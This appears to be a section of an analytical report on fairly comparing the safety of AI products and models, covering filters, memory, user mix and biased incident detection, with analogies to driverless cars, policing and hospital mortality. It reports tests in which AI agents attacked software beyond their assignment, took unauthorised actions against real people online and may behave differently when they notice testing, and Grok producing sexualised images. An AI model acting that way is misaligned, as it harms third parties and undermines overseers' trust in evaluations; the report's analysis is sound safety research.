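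Replays leave out how each model would have shaped the conversation up to that point, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose model P responds badly to 4% of the most delusional histories and model Q to 2%, so Q looks safer in a replay. Suppose also that each model has 10,000 users, and that P calms most of its users early on, so only 100 of them reach that stage, compared with 500 of Q's. If each of these users gets one reply at that stage, P would give 4 bad replies and Q would give 10.

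The old replies in the history can also affect the result. The history presents another chatbot's flattering messages as the tested model's own, and the model may continue in the same style. It could then score badly on a conversation that its own replies would never have led to. This may matter more in *DelusionEval*, whose histories come from conversations that had already gone badly wrong, than in OpenAI's comparisons of its successive models.

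The usual alternative is to have the model talk to a simulated person. In *MindEval* (2025), the model under test plays a therapist and another model plays a patient with a detailed profile, so each reply can change what the patient writes next. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which tested three models on 50 invented patients for up to 20 rounds, suggests that whether the patient adapts can matter a great deal. The models crossed a safety boundary after 9.21 turns on average when the patients followed a fixed progression, and after 4.64 turns when the patients adapted to the replies. However, the adaptive patients were also trying to find weaknesses, which most real users don't do, so the gap partly reflects greater pressure.

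Simulated users have their own faults. The model that played the child in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* sometimes refused to ask the risky questions, and the researchers had to suppress its refusals. Researchers can also control the simulated user more tightly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, uses matched conversations to separate the effect of a user's delusions from the effect of their distress. But if the researchers decide how distress develops, the test can't show whether a model would have relieved it.

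To find out which product keeps people talking longer, researchers would have to assign real people to different developers' products at random and let them talk as long as they liked. Replays and simulations with a set number of rounds can't show this. A trial as large as the one by Fang and colleagues could probably measure the effect on length, but it would be far too small to compare rare incidents. If its 31,857 conversations were split evenly between products A and B from the denominator example, we would expect about two incidents at A and half an incident at B.

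## Should product features, deployment choices and the users a product attracts be held equal?

Whether to hold a product feature equal depends on whether the analyst is comparing the safety of models or of developers' products. A chatbot consists of a model, which writes the replies, and everything the developer builds around it, such as filters, memory of earlier chats and tools for browsing the web or running code. These additions can be confounders in a comparison of models, but they are mediators in a comparison of products, where an analyst who wants the total effect should not adjust for them.

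Filters can confound a comparison of models because a company chooses both its model and its filters, and users get the two together. An analyst who compares two models by their incidents in ordinary use will mix the effects of the models and the filters.

The invented figures below show how the two questions can have opposite answers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million tasks without a filter | 20 | 8 |
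| Share of incidents that the developer's own filter prevents | 90% | 50% |
| Incidents per million tasks with the filter | 2 | 4 |

B has the safer model, but A has the safer product. If both models ran behind B's filter, and it stopped half the incidents from each, A's model would have 10 incidents per million tasks and B's would have 4. That comparison is useful to a business that buys access to a model and builds its own app and filters around it. It is also useful to a security official who worries about stolen models, since a thief wouldn't run the developer's filters. But a parent who relied on it to choose B's chatbot would be accepting twice the risk of A's.

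Incident rates from ordinary use may be especially misleading about models, because developers have reason to put the strongest filters around the most dangerous ones. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first released a model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Drug researchers have a similar problem because doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, which can make a good drug look harmful. With AI models the bias would run the other way, since filters could make a dangerous model look safe.

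### Tests with the filters switched off

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results from testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of its assignment in more than a quarter of runs, several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one.

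This result describes the model, not the released product, because AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity. OpenAI's released products combine refusals trained into the model with classifiers around it and a later search for signs of abuse. We therefore can't tell from AISI's figures whether Astra customers see more of these attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol customers. Nor can we conclude that the product is safe, since the tests didn't measure how many of the attacks the classifiers would have stopped. AISI also cautioned that the model may have behaved differently if it noticed it was in a simulation.

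In December AISI published results from another test of models without their safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no security staff to respond to an attack. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That reply is relevant to the product's safety, but it doesn't dispute what AISI found about the model.

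Tests of the same two models can rank them differently. OpenAI tested whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, which is the opposite of AISI's ranking. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. But OpenAI's announcement mentions the absence of production safeguards only for Sol. If Astra had its safeguards on, the gap between 48% and 0% would include their effect as well as the difference between the models.

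OpenAI also compared the models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The simulation is closer to everyday work than a test built to provoke failures, although OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such evaluations can show.

The test set-up can also greatly affect capability scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with a common set-up and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed. Many news reports then compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the common set-up, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. These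 reports therefore credited Astra with an improvement that came partly from the set-up.

A test can also cause real incidents. In July 2026 AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that customers couldn't buy either model in the configuration AISI tested. An analyst comparing products should therefore report these incidents separately, because adding them to the developers' incident rates would count test events in the numerator when the denominator includes only customers' use.

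### Memory and tools

A developer that turns memory on by default may make its chatbot safer or more dangerous. The chatbot could detect that a user has been getting worse for weeks, or it could bring up and reinforce a delusion from last month. A comparison of products should include either effect.

Some products let users switch memory off. An analyst who compared only people who had done so, hoping for a fairer comparison, would leave out the effect of memory on everyone who kept the default. This would also select unusual users, because people who look through the settings may be more careful than others or have more to hide.

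Tools are harder because one product may do things that another can't. Suppose A's chatbot can pay bills and B's can only chat. A will have incidents of paying the wrong person, and B will have none. If the analyst leaves out every conversation in which a tool was available, A's record will look better than its customers' experience. But if the analyst counts every wrong payment against A, the comparison ignores how B's customers pay their bills.

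The analyst can solve this by comparing how often the same task goes wrong with and without the chatbot. Suppose A's chatbot sends 3 of every 1,000 payments to the wrong person. B's chatbot doesn't make payments, and B's customers, who pay their bills by hand, get 2 of every 1,000 wrong. Using A's chatbot then adds 1 wrong payment per 1,000, not 3. The figure of 2 has to come from a source such as bank records, because B's safety record doesn't include customers' own typing errors. A regression won't solve this problem, since B has no data on payments by chatbot and the estimate would rest on an assumption about what those payments would look like.

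### How a button changed what people asked Grok for

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social network X could edit any image posted there with one click, using Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users then asked Grok to undress people in photos or put them in sexual poses. A product feature can therefore strongly affect the number of harmful requests.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) contains the most detailed public estimate. The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI tool classified 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The sample included 101 images of people who appeared to be children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because that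 estimate depends on so few images, sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

Not all of these images are incidents, because the definition of "sexualised" includes people in swimwear. The researchers didn't see the prompts or the original photos, so they couldn't tell which images were edits, whether the people shown had consented, or whether the original photo was already sexualised. A separate New York Times analysis, reported in The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, counted only women and put the share at 41% or more, or about 1.8 million images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the group's category is broader and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material.

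Several product choices contributed to the flood of images. The company put the editing button on other people's photos, let people use it without paying, and let Grok post the results publicly. The company's head, Elon Musk, also promoted the feature. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the start of the flood to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them.

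X's first public response put the responsibility on users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made. On 9 January the company limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says the company also blocked images of real people in revealing clothes on Grok's separate service and later stopped UK users from making or viewing pornography there.

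These restrictions did not fully solve the problem. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In October 2026 Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. In November, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on lawsuits in which several people allege that the chatbot is directly responsible for naked images based on photos of them as children.

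Adjusting for the number of requests would build X's argument about its users into the statistics. The invented figures below compare two image services with a million users each.

| | Service P, with one-click editing | Service Q, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to undress a real person | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of requests granted | 60% | 10% |
| Images produced | 30,000 | 100 |

P receives 50 times as many requests for these images as Q and grants six times as large a share of them, so it produces 300 times as many images. Adjusting for the number of requests removes the whole fiftyfold difference and makes P look only 6 times as bad. As with jailbreak attempts, the analyst should remove only the part of that difference that users brought with them. If that part were a factor of 2, P's own choices would account for a ratio of 150.

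For Grok, the timing suggests the product had a large effect. The people who use X can't have changed much in the last days of December, so their existing inclinations are unlikely to explain a sudden surge. Some users may have copied Musk or each other, but Musk controls the company, and Grok made copying easy by posting its images in public. Those 11 days may still not be typical, since interest in a new feature often fades even without restrictions.

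### What driverless-car studies adjust for

Within AI, adjusted safety comparisons are most developed for driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports they used are public.

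A study of Waymo's crash rates matched the human benchmark to the places where Waymo operated, the types of road and the type of vehicle. For example, it compared Waymo's driving on ordinary streets with human driving on similar streets, because crash rates on freeways are different. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with other vehicles in which someone reported an injury than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

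Matching by county is still crude, since taxis spend much of their time in busy centres. Another Waymo paper, *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), calculated human crash rates for small areas and averaged them, weighting each area by how much Waymo drove there. The effect on the benchmark depended on crash severity, as follows.

| County | Change in the human crash rate after matching by small area |
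|---|---|
| San Francisco | 10% to 47% higher |
| Maricopa (Phoenix) | 12% to 20% higher |
| Los Angeles | 7% lower to 34% higher |

With this adjustment, a company whose crash rate in San Francisco equalled the county average would appear 9% to 32% better than human drivers. Matching by time of day as well, which the researchers could do only in San Francisco, changed the benchmark by anywhere from a 2% decrease to a 16% increase.

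An analyst who wants to know whether Waymo makes a given trip safer should adjust for where the trip takes place, even though Waymo chooses where it operates. Someone who wants to cross central San Francisco faces the same traffic whether a person or a computer drives, and Waymo didn't make those streets dangerous by offering rides there. Without adjustment, Waymo could improve its record by moving to quiet suburbs, although people in the city centre would still make the same trips with human drivers.

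The route is different, because the car's software chooses it. Suppose a human driver takes a direct 4-mile road with 2 crashes per million miles. A driverless car makes the same trip by a quieter 5-mile route, where humans and the software both have 1 crash per million miles.

| | Human driver | Driverless car | Ratio of driverless to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, on the roads each one used | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
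| Crashes per million miles, on the quiet route only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million trips | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |

Matching by street ignores the benefit of the software choosing a safer route. The simple rate per mile overstates that benefit, because the detour adds an extra mile of risk. Only the rate per trip measures the effect on a passenger who wants to get from one place to another. To calculate it, the analyst should match trips by starting point and destination, but not by route.

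Matching by road can also favour the company. Waymo's public service didn't use freeways in the period Kusano and colleagues studied. On a long trip, a human driver might take a freeway, which usually has fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If Waymo's car took the streets instead, comparing it with humans on those streets would hide the added risk. Short trips across a city centre would rarely involve this choice, so the problem probably matters more as driverless taxis cover larger areas.

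Waymo's cars are newer than most, and new cars often brake automatically in an emergency, so Waymo's safety record may reflect the car as well as the driving software. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles with two groups of human-driven cars. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human-driven cars in general. The reductions were similar when the comparison was limited to recent models, at 86% and 90%. The comparison with recent models is better for judging the driving software, while the comparison with human-driven cars in general is more useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an average car.

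None of these adjustments can show how Waymo would perform on roads it doesn't serve. If a company keeps its cars off icy mountain roads, it has no crash data from those roads to compare, and its record in Phoenix is poor evidence of how its cars would perform there.

The driving studies depend on two things that analysts of chatbots lack. Police records show how often human drivers crash in each area, whether or not Waymo operates there, but no comparable source shows how often people with a given problem come to harm without a chatbot. The passenger also chooses a trip's start and end, whereas a chatbot can influence what its user wants to do next.

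### Who the product lets in

User mix is the most contested factor because people bring their own risks but developers influence which users they attract. A developer can set an age limit, advertise to lonely people or charge a price that keeps out teenagers. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Its incident rate may then fall simply because it has fewer young users.

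One position is that analysts should adjust for the risk users already had when they arrived, even when the developer influenced who they were. A 15-year-old's risk with a chatbot doesn't change because the company also attracts many 40-year-olds. If analysts publish unadjusted rates, a developer can look safer by turning away people in distress, including some who would have been better off with its product. The National Quality Forum reported the same concern about hospitals in the dispute over whether to adjust for patients' poverty.

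The opposing position is that a company that recruits vulnerable people should answer for the consequences. If a company advertises an AI girlfriend to isolated teenagers, it can't fairly ask analysts to lower its incident rate because its users are isolated. Adjustment would hide the harm to people who would never have used a chatbot without the advertising. It would also give no credit to a company that keeps its product away from people it is likely to hurt.

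Which position is right depends on what people would have done without the product. Suppose a million people want to use A's chatbot, and 20,000 of them are at high risk. Among ordinary users of A's chatbot, 1 in 10,000 comes to harm. Among high-risk people, 50 in 10,000 come to the same kind of harm if they use A's chatbot, 30 if they use no chatbot, and 80 if they use a worse one. The table shows how many of the million come to harm, leaving out any effect on other people.

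| A's decision about high-risk people | Harmed while using A | Harmed after A turned them away | Total | A's rate per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits them | 198 | 0 | 198 | 1.98 |
| Turns them away, and they use no chatbot | 98 | 60 | 158 | 1 |
| Turns them away, and they use a worse chatbot | 98 | 160 | 258 | 1 |

A's unadjusted rate falls by half whether turning people away prevents 40 cases of harm or causes 60 more. If A's own rates are the reference, its observed-to-expected ratio is 1 in all three rows, so adjusting for case mix removes this false improvement. But the adjusted ratio then does not reflect either the 40 cases prevented or the 60 caused.

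Advertising has the reverse effect. If A's advertisements bring in 20,000 high-risk people who would otherwise have used no chatbot, the number harmed among them rises from 60 to 100. The adjusted ratio stays at 1 because these users were already at high risk when they arrived. If the same people would otherwise have used an equally risky competitor, the advertisements cause no extra harm, but A's unadjusted rate rises by the same amount.

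Medical trials deal with a similar problem by counting everyone who was assigned to a treatment, including those who never took it. For chatbots, researchers would have to follow everyone who tried to sign up, including people the developer rejected. To measure the effect of advertising, they would have to show it to a random part of the population and follow both that group and the people who weren't shown it. Such studies would be expensive, and a developer rarely has a reason to find out what happened to people it rejected.

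Whether a developer deserves credit for keeping users out also depends on who would be hurt. Someone who wants to use a model for cybercrime endangers other people, so a company that excludes them should get credit unless they do the same damage with another product. OpenAI, for example, says it requires extra security checks before giving people wider access to its newest cyber tools. Someone who is suicidal is mainly in danger themselves, and turning them away could remove a source of help as well as harm. So the earlier conclusion about jailbreaks, that a developer should get credit for identity checks, doesn't automatically extend to vulnerable users.

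The adjusted comparison is the right one for a person choosing a chatbot, ideally with separate rates by age and vulnerability. A regulator judging a company's conduct also needs to know whom the company recruited, whom it turned away and where those people went. Combining everything into a single rate would let good safeguards offset reckless advertising, or strict entry rules offset a dangerous product.

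Even with separate rates, the analyst has to define the groups carefully. Users of a free version, for example, may be younger and poorer than subscribers, which is case mix, but they may also get a weaker model or fewer safeguards, which is the developer's choice. Adjusting for whether someone subscribes would remove both differences. The analyst should adjust for age and income instead, and not for which version people use.

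Data on users' ages are also unreliable if the developer's age checks are weak. A teenager who claims to be an adult will be counted as one, so the company will appear to have fewer incidents among minors than it does, and its adult users will appear more fragile than they are. Written rules don't guarantee that the checks work. When Ofcom investigated X, it found that accounts whose owners hadn't proved they were adults could still reach some age-restricted pornography.

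A developer's own risk labels are even less suitable as a measure of case mix. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company flags as potentially high risk, so an analyst who compares only unflagged users leaves out that protection. Two companies may also flag quite different people, so their flagged users may not pose equal risk.

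## What if the developer decides which incidents are flagged and reported?

Developers use automatic detectors to search their own logs for harm, so an analyst may see only the flagged conversations. Comparing developers on those conversations alone can reverse their ranking, as in these invented figures.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful outcomes | 400 | 100 |
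| Flagged conversations | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful outcomes among flagged conversations | 320 | 80 |
| Share of flagged conversations that were harmful | 4% | 8% |
| Harmful outcomes per 10,000 conversations | 4 | 1 |

The share of flagged conversations that are harmful is twice as high for B as for A, although B has a quarter as many harmful conversations. Both detectors catch 80% of harmful conversations, but A's is much easier to set off and flags 7,680 harmless ones, compared with 920 for B's. These harmless conversations lower A's share far more than B's.

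A flag is a collider, because both the harm and the developer's choice of detector affect whether it appears. The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of harm among flagged conversations = odds of harm among all conversations × (share of harmful conversations flagged ÷ share of harmless conversations flagged)

A's detector flags 80% of harmful conversations and 0.77% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 104. B's detector flags 80% and 0.092%, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 870. A's conversations start with four times the odds of harm, but B's multiplier is more than eight times as large, so a larger share of B's flagged conversations are harmful. Comparing flagged conversations is fair only if the two multipliers are equal. If B used A's detector, it would flag about 7,760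 conversations, and only 1% of them would be harmful.

Dividing the confirmed harmful cases by all conversations removes the effect of false alarms. It gives 3.2 per 10,000 for A and 0.8 for B, which is the correct ratio of 4. But it doesn't correct for harm the detectors miss, so the ratio is correct only because both detectors catch the same share of the harm. If A's detector caught only 20%, A's rate would also be 0.8 per 10,000, and the two developers would look equally safe.

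### Long conversations and press reports

The same error can arise without a detector. An analyst might study only long conversations because most of the serious harm seems to happen there. Suppose products A and B each have a million conversations, a tenth of them with people who arrive distressed. At both products, 30% of conversations with distressed people are long. Product A is designed to hold everyone's attention, so 30% of its conversations with calm people are also long, compared with 5% at B. Long conversations lead to 20 incidents per 10,000 with distressed people and 2 per 10,000 with calm people. Short conversations lead to none.

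| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations with distressed people | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Long conversations with calm people | 270,000 | 45,000 |
| Incidents | 114 | 69 |
| Incidents per 10,000 long conversations | 3.8 | 9.2 |

B looks more than twice as dangerous as A, but it has 39% fewer incidents. A long conversation is often a sign of distress at B but usually not at A, because A's design keeps calm people talking as well as distressed ones.

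In the earlier example, an obscure developer looked deadlier than a famous one because journalists covered only its fatal incidents. Counting press reports can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the famous developer look worse. Suppose each developer has 10 fatal and 200 non-fatal incidents. Journalists report half of the fatal incidents at both companies, but 10% of the famous developer's non-fatal incidents and only 1% of the obscure developer's. The famous developer then has 25 reported incidents, of which 20% are fatal, and the obscure one has 7, of which 71% are fatal. The famous developer looks more dangerous by number of reports and the obscure one by the share that are fatal, although both had the same number of each kind of incident.

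Statistical models may not be able to correct the flaws in data drawn from press reports. Abraham and colleagues fitted one to 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025, using miles driven to account for growth in use. More than half of the months had no incidents, and reports came an average of 170 days after the events. The researchers compared these incidents with the collision reports that California requires from every company testing driverless cars on public roads. They concluded that such models can't determine risk on their own and that experts should use them only as one input.

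### Police records that leave out the people nobody stopped

Researchers who study racial discrimination by police have a similar problem, because police records cover the people officers stop but not the people they see and don't stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines roughly 5 million records of pedestrian stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. The usual method compares how often officers use force on stopped people of different races, after adjusting for circumstances such as place and time.

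If officers stop white people only for serious crimes but stop black people for trivial reasons as well, the white people in the records will be more threatening on average. Officers may then use force equally often on the white and black people they stop. The usual method would find no discrimination, even though officers used force on some black people they wouldn't have stopped had those people been white.

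The correction depends on the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the person had been white. Without a stop, there would have been no force in those cases. So for each minority stop,

extra force because of race = usual estimate + (share of discriminatory stops × rate of force among stopped white people)

For example, if officers use force in 20% of minority stops and 18% of comparable white stops, the usual estimate is 2 percentage points. If 32% of the minority stops were discriminatory, the corrected figure is 2 + 0.32 × 18, or about 7.8 points.

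The stop records contain almost no information about the size of that share, so Knox and colleagues had to take it from other research. One earlier study, which used past arrest rates to account for differences in crime, implied a share of 32% for black people. Another found that stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than stops of black people (3.8% against 2.5%), which implied a share of at least 34%. Using the 32% figure changed the results considerably.

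| Black and Hispanic people, 2003–2013 | Usual method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force that would not have happened to white people | 75,000 | About 307,000 |
| Share of all uses of force against them | 10% | 39% |
| People handcuffed because of racial bias | 10,000 | About 56,000 |

Two later notices, a *Corrigendum* and an *Erratum*, concern a separate table of effects per 1,000 encounters and a sentence describing it.

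The corrected figures also rest on assumptions about behaviour that can't be confirmed from the records. One is that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they wouldn't stop a minority person. This could be false if, for example, officers suspect a white person in a mostly black neighbourhood of coming to buy drugs. Knox and colleagues got similar results after removing stops for suspected drug deals, which makes that exception less worrying.

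*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) argues, more optimistically, that researchers can estimate an important kind of discrimination from such records if they define the question carefully and pay attention to the order of events. For example, a prosecutor decides whether to charge people whom the police have already arrested. Biased arrests affect whose files reach the prosecutor, but a researcher who can see everything relevant in those files can still compare similar cases and find out whether race affects the charging decision.

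The paper calls this condition "subset ignorability". Roughly, it means that among recorded cases with the same recorded facts, people of different races would have had similar outcomes under the same treatment. Whether that is plausible depends on the decision. Knox and colleagues doubt it for police use of force, because an officer's suspicion or sense of threat affects both the stop and what follows, and isn't in the records. Even where the condition holds, the prosecutor comparison is narrower because it leaves out the harm done by biased arrests.

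An auditor could use the reply's approach to check whether an AI company's staff treat similar flagged conversations alike, since the auditor can read the same text as the staff. The approach couldn't measure how much harm the product causes, because that total includes harm in conversations nobody flagged.

Knox and colleagues propose collecting the missing data with highway cameras, which photograph every passing car, including those the police don't stop. Researchers could then multiply the rate of force among stopped drivers by the share of drivers stopped. For developer A, the same calculation gives 4% × 0.8%, or 3.2 confirmed harms per 10,000 conversations. But Knox and colleagues assume that force never occurs without a recorded stop. A chatbot can harm someone without setting off a detector, so for AI the result includes only the harm that the developer found.

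### Providers who look harder find sicker patients

Recording can also distort the expected number in an observed-to-expected ratio. Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (*Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, 2013) studied about 5.2 million Medicare patients in 306 US regions. Doctors in some regions see their patients far more often, so they have more chances to record an illness. The researchers grouped the regions into fifths by the average number of doctor visits in the last six months of life.

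| | Fifth with fewest visits | Fifth with most visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in the last six months of life | 18.0 | 43.9 |
| Deaths per 1,000, adjusted for age, sex and race | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| Deaths per 1,000, also adjusted for recorded illnesses | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| The same, after correcting recorded illnesses for visits | 52.6 | 51.5 |

Adjusting for recorded illnesses made the most-visited regions look 18% safer than the least-visited ones, although their death rates had been almost the same. It also reversed the order of some cities. After adjustment for age, sex and race, Minneapolis had 43.4 deaths per 1,000 and Miami had 51.6. Adding recorded illnesses to the adjustment changed the rates to 53.6 and 42.2.

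Visit rates accounted for about half of the variation in recorded illness but had no correlation with regional mortality, which suggests that the pattern didn't arise simply because doctors made more visits where people were sicker. Wennberg and colleagues also cite a study of Medicare patients who moved house. Patients who moved to regions where care was more intensive received more diagnoses than those who moved to regions where it was less intensive, but death rates over the next three years were similar. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the effect came from looking harder for illness and how much from deliberately exaggerating it on insurance claims.

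AI developers could produce the same bias by looking harder for vulnerable users. Suppose two developers each have a million conversations, 118 incidents and 2% of conversations with users who arrive in crisis. The analyst expects 10 incidents per 10,000 conversations labelled as crises and 1 per 10,000 of the rest. The first developer labels every crisis, so its expected number of incidents is 118 and its ratio of actual to expected incidents is 1. The second labels only a quarter of them, so its expected number falls to 104.5 and its ratio rises to 1.13, although the two are equally safe. Searching harder for incidents has the opposite effect, because a developer that finds more of them has a higher ratio.

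### Palliative care in English death rates

England's hospital standardised mortality ratio is the number of observed deaths divided by the number expected, multiplied by 100. Its model predicts more deaths among patients whose records show palliative care, the care given to relieve suffering in serious illness. A hospital can therefore lower its ratio by recording such care more often.

In an invented example, a hospital has 50 deaths and 50 expected deaths, a ratio of 100. Its staff start recording palliative care for 20 patients who would have received the same treatment anyway. If this record raises each of those patients' predicted risk of death from 20% to 60%, expected deaths rise from 50 to 58 and the ratio falls to 86, although nobody's chance of survival has changed.

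*Palliative Care for Hospitalized Patients With Stroke*, a US study covering 2010 to 2012, found an increase in recorded palliative care but says this may reflect more coding rather than more care. It also notes that use of the palliative care code varied with the availability of palliative specialists, as real care would. So an analyst can't assume that every increase is the result of manipulation.

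England's other main mortality measure leaves palliative care out of its model, so hospitals gain nothing from extra palliative care coding. But this makes a hospital look worse if many people come there to die. The same difficulty arises with kidney failure, except that with palliative care the hospital can change the record without changing anything about the patient.

*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* reports that the mortality ratio for all English hospitals together fell from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011, but cautions that the fall may be only partly real. The paper also cites a finding that removing other recorded illnesses from the model changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of hospital trusts. Recording differences may therefore matter a great deal at some hospitals but little at most of them.

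A simple check is to look at the observed and expected numbers in the ratio separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this for a hospital trust in Shropshire whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Deaths had stayed stable, so the expected number must have fallen by about 16%. Less complete recording of patients' illnesses could cause such a fall even if the patients were as sick as before. An AI developer's ratio needs the same check, which is possible only if the analyst publishes both numbers.

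### Indexes that count blocked attempts as incidents

Some measures of AI incidents combine actual harm with harm that a developer prevented. The incident index that Trout and colleagues built for 2023 to 2025 averages four series. One comes from the AI Incident Database and one counts lawsuits. The other two come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and include account bans, content moderation and reports of suspected child abuse material. The researchers call the index a very noisy signal, partly because it doesn't separate near misses from actual harm.

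Trout and colleagues don't use their index to rank developers, but a ranking based on an index like this could penalise developers for having good safeguards. Suppose two developers each face 1,000 harmful attempts. One blocks 900 and the other blocks 100, and 5% of the successful attempts become public.

| | Strict developer | Lax developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked | 900 | 100 |
| Attempts that cause harm | 100 | 900 |
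| Harms that become public | 5 | 45 |
| Index (blocked attempts plus public harms) | 905 | 145 |

The lax developer causes nine times as much harm but has less than a sixth of the strict one's index.

Trout and colleagues compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use. Their incident index roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80% over the period. They argue that the true fall was larger because the incident index is inflated by counting prevented harm. But they divide each series by its own starting value, so inflation by a constant factor cancels out. Their argument holds only if prevented harm grew faster than actual harm, for example because detection improved.

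The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, and the researchers attribute it partly to missing company data for 2023. This is good evidence that no single series drives the result, but it doesn't rule out a bias that several series share. Both the database and the lawsuits depend on someone outside the company noticing the harm and acting on it. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press increasingly ignores individual incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if the risk stayed the same.

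Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Better detection could be hiding a larger improvement, but the figures don't show whether it is. The figures exclude OpenAI's mass removal of shared chat links in 2024, which followed a policy change and made up over 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year.

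### What reporting rules can and can't fix

Mandatory reporting works best when outsiders can see the event. A collision leaves a damaged car and often a witness, so a company that conceals one risks exposure. A harmful conversation may be visible only to the user and the developer, and the developer has to find it before reporting it.

Ranking companies by how many incidents they report under the EU and Californian rules described earlier could be misleading, even though those rules cover only the most serious incidents, which are more likely to come to light in other ways. If one company has 10 serious incidents and finds 8, while another has 20 and finds 4, the safer company files twice as many reports. Companies may also judge severity differently, so two identical incidents might lead to only one report. Publishing such a ranking would give companies a reason to look less hard for incidents.

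Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modelled on US rules for cyberattacks on listed companies. They also recommend a voluntary, anonymised database like the one NASA runs for aviation. The database could help engineers learn from failures, since people may report more freely when nobody can trace a report to them. But researchers couldn't use it to compare developers, because it would omit developers' names and include only the incidents people chose to submit.

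Incident reports are much more useful for comparison if companies also have to state how many conversations they searched, what their detectors look for and how often those detectors miss known cases. An analyst could then begin to separate a change in harm from a change in searching. Blocked attempts should have their own column because they help show how well safeguards work.

### Common detectors and outside audits

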